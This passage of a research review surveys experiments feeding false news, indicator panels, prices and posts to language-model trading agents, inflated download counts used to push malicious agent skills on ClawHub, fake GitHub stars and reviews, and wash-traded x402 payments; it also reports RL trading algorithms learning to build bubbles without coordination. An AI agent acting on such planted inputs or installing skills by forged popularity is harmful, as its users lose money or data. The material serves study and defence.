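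*Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) predicts that spoofing will be most common in markets of intermediate liquidity. When very few traders are informed, orders presumably carry so little information that fake ones hardly move the price. It is unclear whether the prediction also applies to wash trading, which can be profitable even in a market with almost no real trading if the fake volume gets a token past a filter.

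### AI speculators who exploit trend followers

In all of these cases, someone sets out to mislead the reader, but a model from the Wharton School suggests that trading algorithms could learn to exploit predictable traders without anyone telling them to. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market with a few informed speculators, arbitrageurs with limited means, and investors who buy when the price rises and sell when it falls.

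The speculators were algorithms trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and keeps those that earn the most reward. In the basic version, each algorithm kept a table of the expected profit from every action in every market state. The version in this study could also plan, by accounting for how a trade today would change the market later. According to Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the algorithms waited for a real rise in the asset's value and then bought together, which pushed the price well above that value. The trend followers bought too, the speculators sold to them, and the price came back down.

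The algorithms did this without communicating, which is surprising because such a scheme is hard to hold together. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish a defector. The algorithms coordinated through rules triggered by the price. In the simpler rules from the researchers' earlier work on collusion, a speculator that trades too aggressively pushes the price past a threshold, and the others then trade aggressively too, which reduces the first speculator's profits. The bubbles appear when trend following is strong, according to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026).

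Goldstein considers such experiments fairly reliable guides to real markets because algorithms, unlike human volunteers, can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. That seems right for an algorithm that uses a table of expected profits. But the researchers chose the other traders in the simulation, and real trend followers might learn to stay away.

AI agents could well be among those trend followers. The language models in *Dissecting AI Trading* chased momentum during bubbles, although they reasoned about fundamental value at other times. Changing their prompts made the bubbles much smaller.

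The speculators in the Wharton model manipulate prices, not volume. They take real positions, on which they can lose money, and don't use wash trades. But their purchases also raise volume, so waiting for high volume to confirm a price rise may not protect an agent from such a scheme.

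## Experiments that feed trading agents false market information

Since late 2025, several research groups have fed false information to trading agents built on language models and recorded what the agents did. Nearly all of them used false text, such as invented news or social media posts, and did not alter the market data. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about fake volume, although some are more relevant than others.

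### Planted news and a false indicator panel

*Fake News, Real Crashes* reports the largest experiment. Wang and Saxena's agent follows price trends. The attacker's only change is to add one short item to the news in the agent's prompt.

The researchers wrote 62 of these items and used 47 of them in their two main tests, which covered 15 US stocks. With repeats and side experiments, this came to about 10,000 decisions. They compared each decision with the agent's decision on the same data without the false item. An attack counted as successful if it changed the action (buy, sell or hold) or the number of shares, and the attack success rate is the fraction of runs in which this happened. The agent's decision never changed in 150 repeats of the clean prompts, so random variation in the model's output can't explain the successes.

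Invented facts, such as the arrest of a company's chief executive, changed 79% of decisions. A panel of false technical indicators changed 65%, several invented sources that agreed with each other changed 62%, one-sided selections of evidence changed 53%, and vague claims about sentiment changed 51%.

The panel most resembles false market data. The published example begins "RSI=18, MACD bullish crossover confirmed", followed by claims that institutions are buying heavily and that the stock is a good purchase. (RSI compares recent price gains with recent losses, and many traders expect a price to recover after a reading as low as 18.) Panels like this succeeded 91% of the time when the agent had been about to hold, but only 12% of the time when it had been about to buy.

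The 12% may understate how often agents believed the panel. The panel recommends buying, so an agent that already planned to buy could believe it and still buy, and the attack would count as a failure unless the size of the order changed. Invented facts like the arrest discourage buying, and they changed the decision every time the agent had been about to buy. The 91% is more relevant to a token's creator, who wants purchases from agents that would otherwise do nothing.

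Still, the panel was only a passage in the news block. The real indicators were in the same prompt, as was the real volume.

Another item was a rumour of unusual buying of call options, which are bets that a stock will rise. This claim about trading activity changed 73% of the agent's decisions across the 15 stocks, compared with 71% for a false report of good earnings and 29% for vague optimistic talk.

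### Wording, caution and larger models

The wording of an invented fact greatly affected its success. When Wang and Saxena removed either the source (federal investigators, for example) or the urgent phrasing ("BREAKING") from a report of a chief executive's arrest, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. Adding "unconfirmed reports suggest" to the strongest items cut their success by 60–80%. They tested each item on only one stock, with five runs per wording, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the agent apparently judged a claim by how official it sounded. A volume figure has no such phrasing, and it appears in the same field every day regardless of who did the trading.

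Other news didn't dilute the attack. With up to 240 additional headlines in the feed, the false item still succeeded in all 60 runs.

Cautious instructions helped more. An agent told to trade whenever the trend was clear changed its decision in 70% of runs, compared with 28% for one told to trade only with high conviction. The cautious agent never changed its decision on the three stocks it would otherwise have held, which is encouraging because attackers mostly use fake volume to turn a hold into a purchase. The cautious instructions gave no protection on the other two stocks, which the agent would otherwise have bought.

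The evidence on larger models is thin. The researchers replayed five of their strongest items on five stocks, three times per stock. The average success rate was 65% on GPT-4o-mini, the small model used in the main experiment, 44% on the larger GPT-4o and 45% on GPT-5, a reasoning model. Invented facts succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4o and 43% on GPT-5. The false panel had only 15 runs per model and succeeded in three on GPT-4o-mini, none on GPT-4o and nine on GPT-5.

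Wang and Saxena think GPT-4o detected that the panel contradicted the real indicators in its prompt. If so, the same check wouldn't catch false volume, because the prompt contains nothing to compare its single volume figure with. GPT-5 was more than a year old when the study appeared, and newer models may be less likely to accept false data.

In most of these runs, the false item appeared under a label that marked it as adversarial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item in one comparison, but the same items changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines. Without the label, the attack's success rate on four models from three companies ranged from 46% to 72%. The items were chosen because they had worked well on the original agent, so a typical item would presumably do worse.

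### Teams of agents

Many trading systems divide the work among several models, for example using separate ones to analyze news, prices and social media. Whether this filters out false information depends on how the system combines the models' reports.

Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three multi-agent arrangements, using one item per technique on eight stocks. The single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs. In a chain, where a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator and then a trader, the rate was 28%. In a "star", where three analysts reported separately to an aggregator, which briefed the trader, it was 9%. But when three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader acted, the rate was 74%, because the analysts came to agree on the false story and the trader took their agreement as confirmation.

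The star was the best defence in the study, cutting the success of the false panel from 88% to 3%. On clean data, it made the same decisions as the single agent for all eight stocks, but only one of those decisions was a trade. The test therefore can't show whether the star would act on real breaking news or ignore most news.

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, also found that a single agent did worst. They replayed one month of trading in Apple shares, from November 2021, and planted false, strongly negative posts in the social media feed. In their standard system, a coordinator combined reports from three analysts, only one of which read social media. They varied the share of false posts among those this analyst read, and averaged five runs per setting.

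| Share of posts that were false | Single agent | Standard coordinator | Three overlapping coordinators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| 30% | −5.6 | −3.2 | −0.6 |
| 45% | −5.7 | −3.6 | −1.1 |
| 75% | −5.4 | −4.4 | −0.8 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the month's return. The single agent lost about as much at 15% as at 75%, so a modest amount of false text was enough to cause the loss. In the most robust design, three coordinators each weighed a different pair of sources, and another combined their assessments. The designs ranked similarly with a different language model. Posts that were positive or negative at random did not reduce returns.

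The experiment covers only one stock in one month, and persistent pessimism does the most damage when a share is rising. Sua and colleagues acknowledge that a long falling market could give quite different results. They also assume that the false posts have already passed any filter, so the experiment measures the effect of posts that reach an agent, not how hard it is to get them there.

Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* that voting could fail as a safeguard with only one corrupted analyst. They tested four large US stocks and Bitcoin over 61 trading days in early 2026. In their main system, which ran on GPT-4.1, they replaced 10% of the news articles with invented ones. They counted an attack as successful only if the system switched to the action the attacker wanted. Attacks succeeded on 22% of the possible days when the aim was to make the system sell,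 and on 19% when the aim was to make it buy. With 80% of the articles replaced, the success rate for buy attacks rose only to 31%.

These rates are much lower than Wang and Saxena's, but the two studies used different models, false items and definitions of success, so they can't show how vulnerable a typical agent is.

In the voting version, three analysts each chose an action and the majority won. False news made this system sell on only 0.7% of possible days, but buy on 44% of them. On about as many days, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so the corrupted analyst's vote completed a majority. Corrupting two of the three analysts raised the rate to 69%.

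Fake volume could corrupt several analysts at once. The market analyst reads the volume, the social media analyst reads posts by people who noticed the token in a ranking, and the news analyst finds an article about the day's most traded tokens. All three reports are then based on the same wash trades. The star has a similar weakness. Its aggregator could check an invented story against real indicators, but fake volume makes the market data itself misleading.

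### False prices from a trusted tool

In *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), the attacker tampers with an agent's data tools as well as its news. The researchers gave each agent $5,000 and replayed October's trading in about 100 large stocks. One type of agent chose its own tools and actions, while the other followed fixed steps.

In the first test, the agents received fake news but unaltered prices. The agent that chose its own tools returned 5.3% with fake news, compared with 7.8% without news and 11.6% with real news. The fixed-step agent returned 5.8% with fake news, which the paper calls close to its result without fake news. But other tables in the paper put that result at about 1%, so the agent seems to have done better with fake news. One month of trading is too short to separate such effects from luck.

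The second test replaced the agent's source of prices and social media posts with a fake MCP server. The server behaved normally until a chosen date, 22 October, when it reported Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, each about 60% below the previous price. The agent treated this as a bargain and spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the server showed prices of about $521 and $258, and the agent sold everything. On the third day it decided to do nothing, mistakenly believing it still held its Apple shares.

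Of these experiments, this one comes closest to feeding a language-model agent false numbers through its usual data channel. The agent didn't question a sudden 60% fall in the share prices of two of the world's largest companies, so it would be unlikely to question a jump in a memecoin's trading volume. But the server also supplied false posts that matched the false prices, and the paper describes only this one episode in detail, so the effect of the numbers alone is unknown.

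The test also differs from wash trading in that the server reported prices that never existed, which the agent could have caught by checking a second data provider. If false volume consists of real trades, a second provider may well report the same figure.

### What a changed decision costs

A trading agent can change its decisions often without losing much money. Wang and Saxena ran a two-month simulation with six stocks and $20,000 of buying power, half of it borrowed, and planted false news throughout. Each false optimistic item led the agent to hold about $16,000 of stock. Yet agents that received this news ended up with $1,309 more on average than agents that received no false news, mostly because one stock did very well. False pessimistic news cost agents an average of $309.

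Na and colleagues measured how changing one day's decision affected a $100,000 portfolio. Attempts using planted news earned the victim $4 on average. Overriding the instructions of the system's risk manager changed 97% of decisions but cost the victim only $43 per attempt. A sustained attack with planted news did more damage, cutting the voting system's lead over simply holding the same assets from 12.3 percentage points to 0.3.

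These dollar figures are a poor guide to the losses that fake volume can cause. The simulations fill every order at a historical price, so they omit the price increase caused by the agent's own purchases and a manipulator's sales to the agent at the peak price. Those two effects caused the whole loss in the $5,000 case. TradeTrap also left out slippage and fees.

An attacker who also trades can profit from the victim's mistakes. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which one trading program controlled a language model that wrote social media posts. Through trial and error, the program learned to mislead another trader that followed sentiment, and the program's profit rose by about 50%.

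### Market signals for pricing agents

*Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested agents that set a shop's prices instead of trading assets. In its simulation, language models set prices for two or three competing firms. One firm could edit the market information that a rival's agent read, but it couldn't give the agent instructions or change the underlying market.

The most effective edit was a single sentence of commentary, such as "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand," although demand in the simulation never changed. The researchers scored the firms' average profit on a scale where 0 is the profit under ordinary competition and 1 is the profit under a joint monopoly. The commentary lowered the score from 0.61 to −1.88 with GPT-4o in a two-firm market, and from 0.72 to −0.41 with the newer Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also tested neutral sentences in the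 same position on three small models and found much smaller effects, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result.

The attacker may not have gained anything, because it was drawn into the price war it started. When the misled firm changed its price in the two-firm markets, the other firm's price moved 83–99% as much.

Some models also responded differently when the same number was written in another format, such as "147 cents" instead of "1.47" for a price. For one small Llama model, the format changes raised the score by an average of 1.28. An experiment on volume would therefore have to use one number format throughout, or it might measure the effect of writing "1.5M" instead of "1,500,000".

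Deleting the commentary restored most of GPT-4o's lost score, bringing it to 0.08. Limits on the agent's prices were much less effective, leaving the score at −1.60. Deletion works here because the commentary was designed to be worthless. In a real market, both commentary and volume might be informative.

### False order books

Experiments with false liquidity are older, and their traders are not language models. The spoofing simulation by Wang and colleagues, discussed earlier, first appeared in 2017. Its spoofer could mislead only the traders who used the order book to predict prices.

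Two papers from 2020 test attacks on machine-learning models that predict prices. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, the attacker adds orders to the book, in whole numbers of shares, to make a model that reads the book predict wrongly. The simulation has to track each order because it may stay in the book and affect many later readings, or another trader may fill it, which removes it from the book and leaves the attacker with a real position. The experiment therefore tests false depth directly and includes some of the attacker's costs.

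*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) assumes an attacker with more access, who can alter market data on its way to the trading program. The researchers used known market data to compute one small pattern of changes in advance. This pattern could steer trading programs and fool them on data it wasn't designed for. They tested it on three prediction models using real stock data.

Later simulations examined when spoofing works. *Learning Not to Spoof* found that larger fake orders did more harm, up to a limit, but that their distance from the best price made no difference within the range tested. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that spoofing was much less profitable, and less harmful to other traders, in markets with high liquidity. This fits the general expectation that small markets are the easiest to manipulate.

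The traders in the spoofing simulations apply fixed formulas to the order book, but a language model might respond to the same orders differently or give them little weight.

### The missing test of volume

| Study | What the researchers falsified | Trader | Volume or depth changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | News text | Language model | Neither |
| Sua and colleagues | Social media posts | Language models | Neither |
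| Na and colleagues | News, posts and agents' instructions | Language models | Neither |
| Yan and colleagues | News; in another test, prices and posts | Language model | Neither on its own |
| Lee and Park | Commentary, number formats and the order of entries | Language models (setting prices) | Neither |
| *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* | Orders in the book | Prediction models | Depth |
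| Wang and colleagues | Orders in the book | Simulated traders | Depth |
| *Learning Not to Spoof* | Orders in the book | Simulated traders | Depth |

No published experiment appears to have changed only the volume figure and recorded how a language-model agent responded. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (July 2026) simulates a market in which a large institution can wash trade, or trade with itself, but the small investors who follow the market look only at price changes over the past five days. The wash trades affect these investors because the model assumes that such trades push the price up, so higher volume without a price change would not affect them.

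The missing experiment would be fairly simple and could start from Wang and Saxena's agent, whose prompt already has a line for volume. That line gives one number with no history, so the prompt would also need the token's usual volume for comparison. The researchers would take real data for, say, 300 small tokens and make five copies of each, with the latest day's volume multiplied by 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Price, news, indicators and pool reserves would stay the same. This includes the volume-weighted average price, which doesn't change if every trade in the day grows by the same factor.

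The experiment should record separately whether the agent buys and how much it buys. Wang and Saxena found that 95% of their successful attacks changed the action and only 5% changed the quantity alone, but their agent had no rule that tied its orders to volume. If an agent has such a rule, most of its losses could come from the size of its orders. Running the prompt with and without the pool's reserves could show whether the agent uses the true liquidity when it can see it. To measure the loss in dollars, the simulation would have to fill orders against the pool, so that larger purchases get worse prices, and then let the token's creator sell.

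A low attack success rate wouldn't be enough to call an agent good, because an agent that ignores volume completely would score 0%. The researchers would also need to test the agent on tokens with real volume and known outcomes, to measure how much worse it chooses when it can't see volume.

Enough fake volume will get a token past any volume filter written in ordinary code, so no experiment is needed to show that. How the volume figure then affects the model's decision is still an open question. Wang and Saxena paid roughly $0.0005 per decision, and at that rate ten runs of each of the 1,500 prompts would cost about $7.50.

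## False popularity in markets for agent tools, goods and services

A wash trader usually pays fees, but a download is free, so faking a download count takes little more than a short script. Many agents can install skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for tasks such as managing a calendar. Agents see download counts when they look for new skills. An agent follows a skill's instructions with its user's permissions, so a malicious skill can read the user's files or steal passwords.

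### From a download count to an installation

ClawHub is the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on its user's computer. (In January 2026 they were still called ClawdHub and Clawdbot, and the agent was briefly renamed Moltbot.) Anyone can publish a skill there. *Hijacking trust*, the security company Silverfort's account of its own test, explains how a download led to further installations in early 2026. Each download raised the skill's counter. The search function scored each skill by how well its text matched the query and how many downloads it had. People saw the results on a web page that displayed download counts and placed the most popular skills near the top. An agent searched from the command line, and its language model chose a skill by name, summary and score.

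The agent could not easily ignore popularity, even if its owner told it to disregard download counts, because the score already combined them with relevance.

Agents also tend to choose a skill before they read it. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) explains that they first see only a short description and load the full instructions when they need them. For this reason, the paper treats a registry's ranking as part of an agent's security.

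Popularity counts from different registries aren't comparable. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 skill listings, had to analyse popularity separately on two marketplaces because ClawHub shows downloads and skillsmp shows stars, which are more like bookmarks. An agent that searches both could easily treat 500 downloads as equal to 500 stars.

### Two demonstrations on ClawHub

In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on ClawHub. The skill promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. O'Reilly told The Stack that he raised its download count above 4,000 by requesting the same address in a loop. ClawHub didn't limit requests or check for repeat downloads by the same person. The skill reached the top of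 the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he stopped the experiment. O'Reilly, writing as orlyjamie (2026), said in *What Would Elon Do?* that the original skill only sent an anonymous ping to count how often it ran.

A security briefing by MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has since repeated the false count, describing the demonstration as "achieving 4,000+ downloads within a single hour". O'Reilly faked those downloads, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for the number of people affected.

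By March, ClawHub's normal download route limited requests and counted each user or internet address at most once an hour per skill. Silverfort's researchers read the site's public source code and found a function that added to the download counter without these checks, which the developers had accidentally left open to the public. The researchers published a skill for managing Outlook email, with hidden code that sent them the user's name and the computer's domain name. They then called the function more than 20,000 times. Within minutes, the skill ranked first in its category. Over six days, it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including on computers at several public companies. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and ClawHub fixed it within a day.

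The 3,900 figure is the number of times the skill ran, not the number of installations. If each user's agent ran the skill ten times a day, 65 users could produce that total. Silverfort says "users" installed the skill but doesn't say how many chose it themselves and how many let an agent choose.

In a separate test, Silverfort asked its own OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the malicious skill and explained that it had the highest score. This was apparently a single trial, and Silverfort reports no comparison in which the same skill had its true download count. The agent might have chosen it anyway, since its description fitted the request. The post also promotes Silverfort's own security plugin for OpenClaw.

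Fixing the function made forgery slower but probably not difficult. Under the hourly rule, someone with 100 internet addresses could still add 2,400 downloads a day and reach 20,000 in less than nine days. Orca Security found a similar weakness in another skill marketplace, where a single unauthenticated web request could raise the install count.

### Borrowed popularity and real downloads

A skill can also benefit from popularity that belongs to something else. In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a fake skill that collected users' email addresses. The skill's stars were borrowed, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. Every security scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe. The Hacker News (2026), relying on AIR's own account, reported that the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents through a marketplace and an Instagram advertisement. The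 Next Web accepted that the method works but was unsure of the 26,000 figure. Because AIR also advertised the skill, nobody can tell how many installations came from the stars.

Criminals have used genuine downloads in much the same way. Attackers on skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel, uploaded harmless imitations of real skills, waited for downloads to build up, and then made the skills steal credentials. One family of these skills had over 1.7 million installs, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Zenity Labs, which discovered the campaign, said the figure counts downloads, not victims. Counting only authenticated downloads would do little against this attack, because the downloads may well have been real, though they were of an earlier, harmless version.

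Even a genuine download count may be weak evidence that a skill is safe. *SkillProbe* (2026) found that a skill's download count on ClawHub was only weakly related to its security. The likelihood ratio for safety, as used in the earlier token example, was probably close to 1 even without fake downloads. A high count might still show that a skill is useful.

ClawHub began scanning skills for malware after security researchers published findings in February 2026. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the scanners hadn't blocked. One had a file size inflated beyond the scanners' limits.

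### Six million suspected fake stars

GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code, has a longer record of false popularity. Its users can give a star to any repository (a project's folder of code), and developers often compare star counts when choosing software. Sellers offer stars in batches of 50 or 100.

The largest study of this market is by He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, which they presented in 2026 at ICSE, a major software engineering conference. They built a tool called StarScout and ran it on GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for two patterns:

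- An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
- A group of accounts stars the same group of repositories within short periods. For example, three accounts might be suspicious if at least two of them starred each of three repositories within 30 days.

Sellers have trouble avoiding the second pattern because they promise customers stars by a certain date and have a limited number of accounts. Either pattern can also occur innocently, so StarScout ignores repositories with fewer than 50 suspected stars. Sellers' accounts sometimes star famous projects to look normal, so StarScout also tries to separate those projects from the ones that bought stars.

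StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars and 18,617 repositories, or about 320 stars per repository. The suspected fakes are under 2% of the 326 million stars in GitHub's records, but they are concentrated in a small number of projects. One malware repository had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake. In a malware campaign already confirmed by others, StarScout found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts, so it could be missing a substantial share of fake stars elsewhere. Some of the stars it flags may also be real.

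Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories containing malware, often disguised as useful software. AI projects were among the largest recipients of the rest. He et al. found that fake stars helped promote a repository for less than two months and were a liability after that. This should discourage a startup that wants a lasting reputation, but it matters much less to a malware author whose repository may be gone within weeks.

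### Bought stars and inflated downloads in the field

Observational data can't easily establish whether fake popularity causes people to install software, since projects that buy stars probably promote themselves in other ways too. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested this in 2023 with two randomised experiments on packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software.

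For the first, they found 622 new packages with public GitHub repositories and chose 100 at random. They asked acquaintances to star all 100, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of them. Relative to the untreated packages, the median package without bought stars had gained 19 stars by the end, and the median package with bought stars had gained 69. Downloads didn't increase detectably at any of five checks over the following five months. Neither did other activity on the repositories, such as suggested changes to the code.

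In the second, much larger experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times, while 19,102 others served as a comparison. The fake downloads opened a gap of 83 downloads between the two groups' medians. The gap then stayed roughly constant, whereas it would have kept growing if the fake downloads had attracted real users.

These results are reassuring about small manipulations, but they don't rule out fairly large effects. Downloads vary so much between packages that the second experiment could reliably detect an increase in the average only if it was about 83% or more. Medians vary less, but they wouldn't reveal a few extra victims, and even one company installing malware could be a serious loss.

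Silverfort's skill probably spread in large part because the manipulation was larger. Shen and Sood deliberately kept theirs too small to affect rankings, so they mostly tested whether download numbers impressed developers who had already found a package. Silverfort's 20,000 downloads put its skill first in the search results, where many more people would find it. Developers may also not have noticed the inflated PyPI downloads, which they would see only if they consulted PyPI's database of download logs. Neither ClawHub demonstration had a comparison group, so some of the installations might have happened without any inflation.

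It is unclear whether the experiments' result carries over to agents. Developers have good reason to look beyond stars, because a bad package can break their software, and they can read the documentation and see how active the project is. Shen and Sood point out that this scrutiny is largely absent when an agent selects and installs packages with little supervision. But an agent can read a whole package in seconds, which few developers would bother to do. The outcome may depend mostly on whether the agent's owner has told it to check. Shen and Sood suggest having coding agents choose among the same packages with different star and download counts, which would mislead no real users.

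Many skills also spread without anyone consulting a ranking. Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, traced 2.19 million cases in which a GitHub repository acquired a skill. Repositories mostly copied whole catalogues of skills at once, and stars were a very poor guide to which repositories others copied from. A security review of the 100 repositories with the most stars at the start of April 2026 would have prevented 0.5% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 14.9% for a review of 100 repositories chosen mainly by past copying. A skill counts as high-risk if it can do dangerous things, such as running programs, even if it isn't malicious.

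### How shopping agents weigh ratings, reviews and badges

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) has already tested shopping agents in an experiment close to the one Shen and Sood propose. The researchers built a mock online shop called ACES, where an agent saw eight products of one type, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four and had to choose a good one for a typical person. They shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, average ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly assigned labels, including "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", a badge that presents a product as the shop's recommendation.

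The review counts therefore included a random element unrelated to the products. In effect, the agents were choosing among listings with partly false popularity figures. Researchers have yet to run this kind of test on trading volume.

Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard choice model to about 3,800 to 4,000 decisions per language model. The choice model gives each product a score, and the chance of choosing a product is proportional to e raised to that score. Having n reviews adds β ln(n) to a product's score, so doubling its reviews multiplies the odds of choosing it by 2^β. For GPT-4.1, β was 0.739, so doubling the reviews multiplied the odds by 1.67.

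The table starts with a product the agent would choose 10% of the time. Applying this calculation to the study's coefficients gives the figures for reviews and rows.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
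| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.6% |

A seller who doubled a product's number of reviews could raise its price by 19% without making it less attractive to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4. The figure is 37% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Each fake review also has more effect on a new product. In the fitted model, the effect depends only on the ratio of the new review count to the old one, so adding 90 fake reviews to a product that has 10 has the same effect as adding 9,000 to a product that has 1,000. But the researchers chose this logarithmic form in advance, and it may not hold for changes much larger than those they tested.

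Fake popularity can sway an agent directly and also by moving a product up the page. ACES positioned products at random, but real shops and registries often place popular items higher. With GPT-4.1, a product's chance of being chosen would rise from 10% to about 34% if doubling its reviews also moved it to the top row. If the shop awarded its badge partly on sales or ratings, the same fakes could also help the product earn the badge and raise its chance further.

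The agents did treat sponsored products less favorably, which suggests some caution about paid promotion. But fake reviews, unlike a shop's advertisements, aren't labeled.

The agents still favoured certain positions and the "Overall Pick" badge when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of data, so the page's appearance does not fully explain these effects. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to put price first reduced the influence of the badge.

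The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched from the bottom row to the top between a preview version and the official release. The agents also couldn't open product pages or read the reviews, so they couldn't check whether the reviews looked genuine.

### One dishonest reviewer

New products are vulnerable for another reason. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated a site with 50 items of varying quality, where users were more likely to try an item and rate it if its displayed average rating was high. Ordinary users rated honestly, with some random error. One malicious reviewer submitted only two ratings, giving the worst item the highest possible score and the best item the lowest.

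When items had no earlier reviews, these two ratings noticeably distorted the final rankings. The worst item rose many places because its false rating attracted attention, and the best item fell. The damage was much smaller when each item already had two honest reviews, and almost negligible with five or ten. This is largely because honest reviews dilute the effect of a false one on the average. If an item deserves two stars, one honest review and one false five-star review average 3.5, but ten honest reviews and the same false one average about 2.3.

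A reviewer who dishonestly rated just two items did more harm than one who did so for many. Rating many items dishonestly made them harder to tell apart, so no single item gained as much attention. A detector that looks only for accounts with many suspicious reviews could therefore miss the more damaging attack.

Some of the simulated users were contrarians, who preferred to rate items with low averages. Making 10% of users contrarian removed much of the damage, and further increases helped less. Contrarians were better at stopping the bad item's rise than at restoring the good one. This protection might be weaker in a market full of agents, since there may be few contrarians if most agents run on a few language models with similar preferences. The simulation is quite abstract, though. It has one attacker who acts at the start, while a real seller could buy enough fake reviews to outnumber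 ten honest ones.

### Payments by agents over x402

Fake customers can make payments as well as write reviews. x402, a protocol built by the crypto exchange Coinbase, lets software pay for web services without opening an account. When the software requests a service, such as a web search, the server replies with a price. The software then resends the request with a signed payment authorisation, and an intermediary called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain. A request often costs a cent or less.

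As in wash trading, a forger who pays himself keeps the money. The facilitator covers the blockchain's transaction charge, so faking payments can cost the forger almost nothing unless the facilitator passes that charge on. Payments therefore aren't always stronger evidence of popularity than downloads, even though a real buyer gives up money.

Estimates of how much agents spend this way differ widely. Bloomberg reported $24 million over 30 days, citing the protocol's own website. Blockchain data from the analytics firm Allium showed about $3 million for the same period, according to Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. A filter built by another firm, Artemis, removed suspected wash trades and left $1.6 million. The filter accounts for about $1.4 million of the $22.4 million difference between the highest and lowest figures. Levine doesn't explain the rest, which may not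 all be wash trading, because the website's figure may measure something else.

Levine is an investment partner at a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in crypto companies, and according to the article's disclaimer, some of its information may come from companies in the firm's portfolio. He chose to publicise the lowest number, so exaggeration is less of a worry. But he also argues that the big companies adopting x402 are betting on its growth, which suits an investor in the field.

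*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), published in September for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, gives newer figures. Hodge found $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. If the $24 million figure for 30 days were comparable, it would be almost half of the payments made in about 16 months. Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers, which left $25.62 million. These screens are fairly crude, and a seller could pass the last one by buying from himself with ten wallets.

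Only a small part of the remainder seems to come from agents. Ordinary scripts can also pay through x402, and the blockchain doesn't show what initiated a payment, so Hodge used two tests. The looser one counted wallets that made small payments of varying amounts. The stricter one counted only those that also kept this up for months and either appeared in a public register of agents or paid more than one seller. The results were 7.5% and 0.6%, or about $1.9 million and $150,000 over the whole period. An agent that repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price would fail both tests, so the true share could be higher. Hodge concludes that agents' commerce will need more monitoring, and TRM sells tools for monitoring such payments.

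Counting payments instead of dollars gives an even less reliable picture. *x402 on Polygon* (Jun, 2026) reports that Artemis classified an average of 64% of x402 transactions as "gamed" over the 91 days to 7 February 2026. Outsiders can't check the firm's method, which it keeps secret so that forgers can't adapt to it. In late January, the number of transactions that passed Artemis's filter rose sharply on Polygon, one of the blockchains that x402 uses. Jun traced 91.8% of the Polygon transactions he examined to 30 new wallets. Each made about 3,800 payments a day, nearly all of one cent and to the same address, and all 30 slowed down at the start of February.

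The address belonged to a platform that sells data to AI agents, so the wallets may have been real customers running a large test. They may instead have been bots set up to make the platform or the blockchain look busy. Jun couldn't tell which from the blockchain alone. The 30 wallets made about 1.93 million payments, and an agent that chose a data provider by its number of payments would have counted them all, even though they were worth only $19,300 in total.

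## Detecting wash trading from trade statistics

Centralised exchanges usually leave accounts out of their public trade records, so nobody can identify individual wash trades from those records. Researchers instead compare thousands of trades with ordinary traders' habits, on the theory that programs making fake trades produce different trade sizes and timing.

### Three tests of trade size

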